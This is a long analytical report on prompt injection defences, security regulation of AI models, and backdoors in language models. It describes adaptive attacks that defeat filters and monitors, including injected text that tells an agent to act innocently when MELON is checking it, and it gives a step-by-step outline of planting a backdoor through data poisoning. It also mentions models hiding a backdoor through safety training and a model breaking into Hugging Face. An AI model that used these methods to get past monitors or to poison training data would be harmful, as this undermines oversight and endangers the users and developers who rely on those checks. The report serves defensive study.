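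Having a control or knowing about a flaw doesn't mean that anyone will act. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in a random number generator in a NIST standard could have kept a secret way to predict its output. They were outsiders testing the design without trusting its makers, as the engineering argument recommends. But NIST didn't advise people to stop using the generator until September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

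### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act contains the rule that most resembles a security requirement. Under it, high-risk AI systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The article lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including data poisoning, doctored pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The list doesn't name prompt injection, though an outsider who uses it to hijack an assistant is plainly altering the assistant's outputs.

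The article does not define a test for meeting this duty, such as a maximum attack success rate or a named benchmark. It requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and leaves the European Commission to encourage others to develop ways of measuring. Under other articles, a provider is presumed to comply if it follows an official European standard or holds a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme that covers these requirements. Engineers on standards committees will therefore supply most of the technical content. Many systems will fall outside the duty once it starts to apply, because "high-risk" mostly means uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. An ordinary mail assistant would usually not be covered.

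Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the law again sets no number for "adequate." Providers must also carry out adversarial testing to find large-scale risks from the model, a broader aim than checking whether an outsider can steal or hijack it. The EU's code of practice of July 2025, which companies can follow to show compliance, is more specific. Signatories commit to stating which attackers they aim to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. This is part of a threat model, and it at least gives a tester something definite to check.

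In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also called SB 315, became law in July 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, 2026). From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

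A company's duty is to describe its security practices and follow them, and an auditor can check that without checking whether anyone can steal the weights. Hunton's summary mentions no minimum level of protection or required break-in test, so a company that honestly described mediocre security might pass. An auditor could still choose to hire people to attempt a break-in.

The Act may still matter because it makes some corporate policies enforceable. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says that from January 2027 the Act prohibits material false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, and lets the state's attorney general bring civil cases. A company that publishes a strong security promise and then ignores it would risk a penalty, though this also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic supported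 the bill, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), while the industry group TechNet objected to the audits.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its text. The companies commit to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording treats the model as a possible attacker. It would cover some hijacked agents, since an agent that follows a stranger's orders may well access systems in unintended ways. However, the four commitments don't mention theft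 of model weights.

The auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and each company decides how these should operate. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The signatories set deadlines for their commitments on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. Folha de Pernambuco's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) reports that the companies stressed the need to develop auditing standards and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum.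 The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Letters from Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, deal with outside attackers much more directly. According to Alper's Reuters article, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI the day after the signing. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their weights, and he asked what they do to prevent it. The letters contain no technical test. They also create no legal duty, because a senior member of the minority party can ask for documents but can't issue a subpoena alone. Full answers would still give Congress evidence that an audit of paperwork can't provide.

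A government that wanted to put a real test into law would need people to design it. The Frontier Model Forum says many problems in agent security still lack standard benchmarks or adversarial testing methods. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an obvious candidate to help because it worked on the injection benchmark used for Claude Opus 5. But *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, shows that Khanna was asking in August why the center had no permanent leader. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary scheme for examining advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* says the order provides for classified benchmarks. Secrecy may stop developers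 from training their models to pass, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

### Missing techniques or unused ones

Engineers who favour strict enforcement concede that it can't turn a bad policy into a good one. The Frontier Model Forum says the security of some access controls depends on how carefully people implement them. Someone has to fund that careful work and notice when people become careless.

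Supporters of governance have to concede that a law can't require a technique nobody has invented. If a regulator ordered every company to eliminate prompt injection tomorrow, the companies would have to withdraw their agents or break the law, because nobody knows how to eliminate it. An argument in Anderson's paper also supports the engineering side. In a simplified version, a program has a million flaws, all equally hard to find. A well-funded defender finds and fixes 10,000 of them, and an attacker finds one. The chance that the defender had already fixed that one is 1%. Stronger incentives to find and fix flaws would therefore help slowly, while a design that removes a whole class of flaws, as prepared statements do for SQL injection, could help at once.

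The dispute is largely a factual one about whether breaches happen because the necessary technique doesn't exist or because someone didn't use it. If techniques are missing, spending on research should do more good than spending on audits, and rule-makers can mainly help by restricting dangerous uses in the meantime. If techniques exist but go unused, liability, inspections and better default settings should prevent many breaches without any new science. SQL injection persisted because programmers were slow to use a known fix, while prompt injection has no complete fix yet.

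The evidence is poor, partly because companies choose much of what the public learns. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes a September letter in which ten members of the House said they couldn't rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". They pointed out that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had broken into Hugging Face. A company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, so even a strict reporting law would give an incomplete count.

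Full records wouldn't settle every case either, because a technique can exist and still be impractical. For example, information flow control is decades old, but CaMeL, which applies it to agents, failed most of its tasks when other groups tested it. A company that left such a system out of its product may have been negligent, or may have judged correctly that customers wouldn't use an agent that failed so often.

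## Whether trained defences hold against attackers who adapt

A company that leaves strict enforcement out of its agent usually relies on a trained model and filters. Developers report low attack success rates for these defences, but the rates are reassuring only if they hold against an attacker who has studied the defence and keeps trying.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Suppose a developer tests an agent on 500 planted commands, most of which openly tell it to drop its earlier instructions. If the agent has learned to ignore commands like these, the measured attack success rate will be close to zero. But an attacker who fails with them can instead disguise data theft as a routine step in the user's task. The measured rate is accurate only for attacks like those tested.

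An adaptive attacker designs an attack to beat a particular defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term covers two abilities: knowing how the defence works, and improving an attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. Security engineers normally assume a serious attacker has both.

Researchers in image recognition ran into this problem first. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly, and usually finds these changes by following the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error responds to each pixel. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for example by adding a random step or one that has no gradient. Standard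 attacks then failed because they could not follow the gradient, although images that fooled the classifier still existed. The three researchers replaced the steps that had no gradient with smooth approximations and averaged over the random ones, which defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

One of the other two defences, from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, held up. It trained the classifier on new attacks, which a program computed at every training step against the classifier's current version. People on both sides of the argument about language models can cite this history, because most defences failed but one kind of training did protect models, at least against the kind of attack it used.

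### Twelve defences attacked again

In October 2025 a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried the same exercise on language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. The defences were of four kinds:

- **Prompts.** Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds wording that a program has optimised against jailbreaks.
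- **Training.** The team tested StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, described earlier, and Circuit Breakers, which mainly targets jailbreaks.
- **Filters.** These were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of attack. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and suspects any tool call that appears in both runs.

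Every attack repeated the same loop of proposing some text, scoring the result and revising the best candidates. The team ran this loop in four ways. The first was gradient search with the GCG program described earlier, which proved unreliable, and the team used it only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking model made five tries per session and learned from its scores. In the evolutionary version, one language model rewrote promising earlier attempts and another graded them from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries to the target. In the fourth version, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

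The trained defences did badly. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, and the evolutionary search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning beat both StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested. The next table shows the evolutionary search against the other AgentDojo defences, using 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. "Fixed" means AgentDojo's standard attack template.

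| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
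| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Testing with fixed attacks was most clearly misleading for GPT-5 Mini. With no added defence, the model resisted every fixed attack, but the search hijacked it in three quarters of cases. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacking model had details of the defence. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search reached a 76% success rate without them. With them, the attacking model wrote text that told the agent to behave innocently if it was only summarising, which is the task MELON gives the agent in its second run. The success rate rose to 95%.

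The search in these experiments had an advantage that real attackers may lack, because it received the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial product may not reveal. The team also left out designs like CaMeL, because most of the selected attacks couldn't work against an agent that plans before it reads. They note that such designs suit fewer tasks. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on these particular filters and training methods, but not against fixed limits on actions.

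Training did make the attackers work harder. The median successful search needed 14 queries against an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion weights and 37 against Meta-SecAlign, which is built on that model. The increase makes little difference to an attacker who can automate the search, though it might matter to one who gets only three attempts.

People were better attackers than programs. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt a scenario and the search had only one run. But the best individual who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75%. A developer who tests only with automated attackers will probably miss some attacks that a skilled person would find.

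### What the public competitions found

Gray Swan, the security firm behind several of the benchmarks described earlier, has run much larger contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, with 22 models and $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Attackers broke every model in every type of scenario it faced. The contest included both direct attacks by users and attacks through text planted by outsiders. The planted text worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

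The organisers then built a benchmark from the best attacks. A single query made models break a rule in 20 to 60% of the scenarios, and for most models ten queries raised that to nearly 100%. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures reflect what an attacker with a good collection of attacks can do rather than a beginner.

A second contest dealt only with planted text. Dziemian and colleagues also required the agent to hide the attack from the user in its final answer. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Robustness varied widely among models of similar ability. Dziemian and colleagues attribute it more to a model's family and training than to its capability, which adds to the case for training.

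In the same contest, only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Customers need the first rate to estimate how often an attack will work and the second to judge whether a determined person can get in.

Attacks that beat strong models also often worked on weaker ones. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of those that had beaten an open Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. One template, based on the claim that the agent was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

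Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause. A stranger sending an email usually knows much less, but may have more time than the three weeks participants had.

### What repeated tries add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

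1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Attackers' actual success rates can be higher or lower than this formula predicts. Attackers learn as they go, which raises *p*. In Nasr and colleagues' test of Data Sentinel, the attacking model did badly at first, found a few partial successes, and then quickly refined them into an attack that worked. Differences between tasks, however, make the formula overestimate success. Suppose attacks always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has still broken only 1% of them.

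The Claude results given earlier suggest that the second effect can be large. If attempts were independent, the success rate against Opus 4.5 would have risen from 4.7% on the first try to 99% after 100, but the measured rate was 63%. Some tasks seem to resist nearly everything the automated attacker produces. Developers therefore have to measure the rate for 100 attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

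None of this protects the public from an attacker who doesn't care whom they hit. If someone sends the same email to a million assistants and it works on 1% of them, the expected number of victims is 10,000, whether or not the successes are independent.

Rate limits reduce *n*. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent try succeeds 9.6% of the time with ten tries, compared with 63% with a hundred. But a limit on messages to the victim doesn't restrict how much the attacker can practise on their own account.

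Detection can do more. Suppose the defender notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + d − pd).

With p = 1% and d = 10%, this comes to about 9%, even if the attacker would otherwise keep trying forever. With d = 50%, it is about 2%. The difficulty is keeping the attacker out for good. An attacker who can open ten new accounts gets ten such chances, which together give about a 62% chance of success when d = 10%. Detection therefore works best where a new identity is hard to get, as it is for a supplier with a contract, and worst for email from strangers.

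### When a larger collection of attacks gives a weaker agent

Developers often respond to adaptive attackers by finding more attacks and training on them, as OpenAI does for its Atlas browser. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that training on a bigger collection of attacks can produce a worse defence. They ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks, kept every attack that worked, and trained two small models on each collection. They then attacked the trained models on 40 new tasks in three ways that the training hadn't included. The table gives the highest success rate among the three.

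| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct actions | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct actions | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith produced the larger collection of attacks for both models. On Qwen3-4B, it found 7,132 working attacks and broke 68.75% of the practice tasks, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and broke 33.39%. Yet training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons.

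The experiment compares two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training made an agent easier to hijack than it would have been without that training. Only the first row has a sizeable gap, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other rows differ by one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them.

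He and colleagues suggest that the generators kept producing the same few tricks. For instance, once a generator learns that it helps to claim the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by repeating that claim on new tasks than by trying something else. Both generators have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to wording, so a generator can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

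To test this, the team built a third generator that earned extra reward for a working attack only if a language model judged that known techniques didn't explain it. This generator collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and training on them gave the lowest attack success rates in all four comparisons, between 2.5% and 20%, so a large training set was not harmful in itself. Variety probably explains the improvement, but this isn't proven because the generators also differed in other ways. A developer's report of training on a million attacks is therefore of little use unless it includes how many different ideas those attacks contained.

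A low hijack rate can also hide damage to the agent, because an agent that often fails at ordinary tasks will sometimes fail at the attacker's task too. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama model completed from 40% to 15%.

### Adaptive tests of newer models

In their complete method, He and colleagues also have the agent check whether each planned action serves the user's request. They tested it with an evolutionary search that made up to 248 attempts on each of the 40 tasks.

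| Model | No added defence | Another trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

Of the published results here, this is the best sign that training can help against an attacker who keeps revising. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to rank instructions by source, and the search still hijacked it in 37 of 40 tasks, so training does not always suffice. PIPETTE also needs a harder test, because the attacking model had only 4 billion weights and was given no instructions about how PIPETTE works. It could revise its attacks, but it did not use knowledge of the defence, which is the other ability of an adaptive attacker. Two failures in 40 are also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 17%.

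*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) cites recent evidence that optimisation-based attacks work less well on larger and newer models. One reason, according to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), is that an attacking model trained on an easy target such as GPT-4o mini still fails against a frontier model, and if every attempt fails, it gets no reward to learn from.

The failure could mean that the newer models have fewer weaknesses. It could also be misleading, as in 2018, when attacks failed because the search had no signal to guide it. *Climbing the Hill* offers some support for the second explanation, since an attacker that practised on a graded series of targets did significantly better against frontier models than earlier reinforcement-learning methods. Both explanations may be partly right.

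Defenders are using the same tools. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an automated attacker at large scale and using it to set tasks for the defended model during training. This method is closer than StruQ or Meta-SecAlign to the one approach that held up in image recognition, so the failure of those two isn't good evidence that it will fail too. However, as with certified robustness, the defence has to cover much larger changes to the input than it did for images.

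### How skilled real attackers have been

Most of the planted instructions found outside the laboratory are crude. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for text aimed at AI systems. It first used a program to pick out pages with familiar phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify the suspicious text by purpose, and people checked the results. Many of the early hits were articles about prompt injection.

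Most of the real ones were pranks, requests to recommend a business over its rivals, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number aimed at stealing data and several that would delete a user's files if an agent obeyed. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

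The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so the increase could be a few pages or a great many. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It also excludes private email, where someone after a particular company's data would be more likely to plant an attack. A search for familiar phrases will miss attackers who avoid them. The security firm Forcepoint published its own evidence of injections on live websites in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

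These scans count attempts rather than victims, and an attack that hides itself from the user, as Gray Swan's contest required, might never be recorded. Still, the scan suggests that many people planting text on the open web today use methods closer to a fixed list of known tricks than to Nasr and colleagues' search. A model that scores well on a static benchmark probably has real protection against them. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more skilled, because agents can now do more and so are more worth hijacking, and because attackers can automate their work.

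### A test that would settle the question

Supporters of training can fairly say that the broken defences were mostly academic prototypes or small filters, and that the best commercial models have improved much since then. Sceptics can reply that most of the defences that failed had also shown low attack success rates beforehand. Another benchmark of old attacks would not settle the disagreement.

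A better test would freeze one leading agent, with its normal tools and safeguards, and publish how the defences work. Skilled attackers would have several months, the best automated tools, enough money to keep going, and unlimited practice on their own copies of the service. They would then get a small number of tries at accounts they had never seen, with the product's usual rate limits and detection switched on. The tasks would have to include ones like answering overnight mail, where the agent must act on some of what strangers write. An independent body would report the share of tasks broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, the cost of each successful attack, and the number of honest requests the agent refused.

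The organisers should run the same attack on a version of the model without the special training, and on an agent restricted from outside the model, as in CaMeL. If the trained agent's curve levelled off at a low rate while the untrained one's kept climbing, there would be much more reason to trust training than there is now. If skilled attackers eventually broke most tasks on both the trained and untrained agents, training would have only delayed them, and designers would need to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Even a good result would be provisional, because a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

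Parts of this already exist. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, says Gray Swan's contest has run repeatedly through August 2026. It also describes a new three-week contest, with large prizes, for attacking agents in the software that companies ship. This is much closer to real use than a static benchmark, but an attacker who has found something worth stealing may keep trying for longer than three weeks.

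## Whether a model can be shown to be free of tampering

Gray Swan's contestants attacked finished models. A more patient attacker could start earlier, while the developer is still collecting training data.

A developer who trains a model to resist manipulation assumes that nobody has tampered with the training. If someone has, the model may pass every injection test and still obey a phrase that the testers never tried. Enforcement outside the model requires only that the trusted computing base be sound, because a monitor blocks a forbidden action whatever made the model request it. So the case for training depends more on whether anyone can show that a model is clean, though enforcement doesn't avoid the problem entirely.

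### How a backdoor gets into a model

An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor by data poisoning would go about it roughly as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and a behaviour that should follow it.
2. They write documents in which the behaviour follows the trigger, and publish them where a developer is likely to collect training data.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour more probable after the trigger. The trigger hardly occurs anywhere else, so little in the clean data works against this.
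4. The developer tests the model. Without the trigger it behaves normally, and the tests find nothing.
5. After release, the trigger turns up in the model's context and the behaviour follows.

An attacker can deliver the trigger through an email or a web page. They can also choose ordinary words that users will type anyway, which requires no contact with the victim. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested agents with backdoors of this kind, which misuse the agent's tools to send data out. Triggers of two or three words set off the backdoor more than 96% of the time, and at most about 0.3% of unrelated requests set it off by accident. The agents' scores on MT-Bench, a common test of conversation, fell by less than 1%, so a buyer comparing scores would not have noticed the backdoor.

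### How much poison it takes

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on the usual amount of data, about 20 tokens per weight. The other 36, all from the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount.

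The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The team chose to plant a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure, which was writing gibberish after the trigger. They measured it using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 was enough to mean visibly garbled output.

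The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200, but it didn't work with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that data, the share assumed in one earlier experiment, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents. One person could publish 250 web pages in a few days, although the developer's filters might remove them from the training data.

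Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data included 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic later stages, which is a large gap in the experiment. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers also planted only simple behaviours, and Anthropic limits its summary of the finding to low-stakes ones. The experiment doesn't show whether 250 documents could teach an agent to steal files.

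Older evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is less reassuring. In a 2024 Anthropic study described by The Decoder, models with a backdoor kept it through safety training, and training them against the bad behaviour made them better at hiding it until they were in use. But the researchers planted those backdoors after the first stage of training, so the study doesn't show whether backdoors planted during that stage would survive.

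### Poisoned code and poisoned filters

Code is a worrying target because a planted flaw can look like an ordinary mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a handful of crafted files steered a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions, and the attack could be aimed at a single project. It also cites work that hid the poison in parts of files the model never reproduces word for word, so scans for known bad code missed it.

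Whether anyone would notice a poisoned model's suggestions depends partly on how often clean models also write vulnerable code, and estimates vary widely. In *Poison with Style* (2026), clean models filled in missing functions in 1,000 secure code bases and wrote vulnerable code less than 2% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study that put the share at 62% or more, so the tests must have differed a great deal. If the higher figure is closer to everyday use, a few poisoned suggestions would be very hard to spot.

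The classifiers that developers place around a model are vulnerable to the same attack. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic study from April, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) poisoned filters meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons and similar harms. They put a fake administrator's password in front of some harmful requests and labelled those requests harmless. About 32 examples were enough to let almost any harmful request through when it carried the password, whether the training set held 8,000 examples or 33,000. In a version built on Claude Haiku 4.5 with Anthropic's internal data, 32 examples let through 67 out of 100 harmful requests, and 128 let through all 100. The team ran the Haiku test only once for each number of examples.

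The poisoned filters were often somewhat easier to fool with other tricks, which might have alerted the people testing them. The attacker could often remove this side effect by adding correctly labelled examples that contained nearly the right password, but on the smaller model this took 256 such examples as well as 256 poisoned ones. Bowers and colleagues considered an employee or a misaligned AI with access to the data. An outsider would first have to gain that access, perhaps through a contractor who supplies examples.

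### A backdoor that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain backdoors that no feasible amount of testing would find.

Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

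Suppose a bank pays a dishonest firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The firm adds a small circuit that checks whether some unimportant digits of each application form a valid digital signature on the rest. If they do, the circuit overrides the classifier and approves the loan. The firm can then sell approvals by telling applicants which digits to change. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it will detect the backdoor only if one of them carries a valid signature, which the bank would have to forge. The proof that such testing fails assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

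This method works on any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can't inspect the network. An engineer who studied the network might find the circuit but still couldn't produce an application that triggers the backdoor.

The second construction hides the backdoor from someone who has every weight and all the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that classifies an input *x* by the sign of

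Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and leaves them alone. Training adjusts only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer instead draws the gᵢ so that, for one secret vector *k*, every product gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an application then moves each cosine by half a turn. Since

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt),

every term changes sign, the sum changes sign with them, and a refusal becomes an approval.

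To detect this, the bank would have to tell the doctored gᵢ from ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient way of doing so would also solve a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same kind of problem. Proof that the firm had run the agreed program on the agreed data would not help the bank, because the firm tampered only with the random numbers. The bank would have to supply those numbers itself or check how the firm drew them.

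### Whether the theory reaches language models

The random-number construction covers networks whose single hidden layer is untrained, whereas language model developers train every layer. Another weakness is that anyone who sees one application before and after the change can find *k* by subtraction. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that people without the secret can find misleading inputs that work even better.

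Their own construction extends to deep networks, and no amount of computing can reliably distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one. Anyone with the secret can find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which might help someone get past a face-recognition system. But the first layer again has to be random and frozen, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much.

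*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows how the idea could carry over to language models. It assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models, which means transforming them to hide how they work. Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions inefficient and "far from practical". So no published proof shows that an undetectable backdoor could sit in the kind of language model people use now, though none rules it out.

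All these constructions require control of the weights, the random numbers or the training program. A supplier who publishes a doctored model has that control, and so does an intruder on the developer's computers, but someone who only plants documents on the web doesn't. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the responses in poisoned training examples. He proves that if such a rule can be installed, it can also be reconstructed.

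The argument is short. Let *S* be the attacker's set of labelled examples, Train(S) the model that results, and B(M, x) a check of whether the backdoor in model *M* fires on input *x*. If the attack works, then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a program that recognises triggers, and it came from the examples alone. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good one. Conversely, if no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, training can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

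Kaneko tried this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on whether one secret position held a large number, the attacker's model recognised triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction was 85 to 93% accurate. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

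However, the defender needs examples of the trigger at work. An incident or a lucky test might provide them, but a company that has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from discovering that a backdoor exists, and his theorem covers only reconstruction.

### How well detectors work in practice

Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner in February that looks for backdoors in models whose weights are public. Models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner first has the model generate a lot of text and looks for recurring strings. It then ranks these strings as possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one.

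According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models (88%) poisoned with a backdoor that produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the false alarm rate could still be up to about 21% at the 95% confidence level. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

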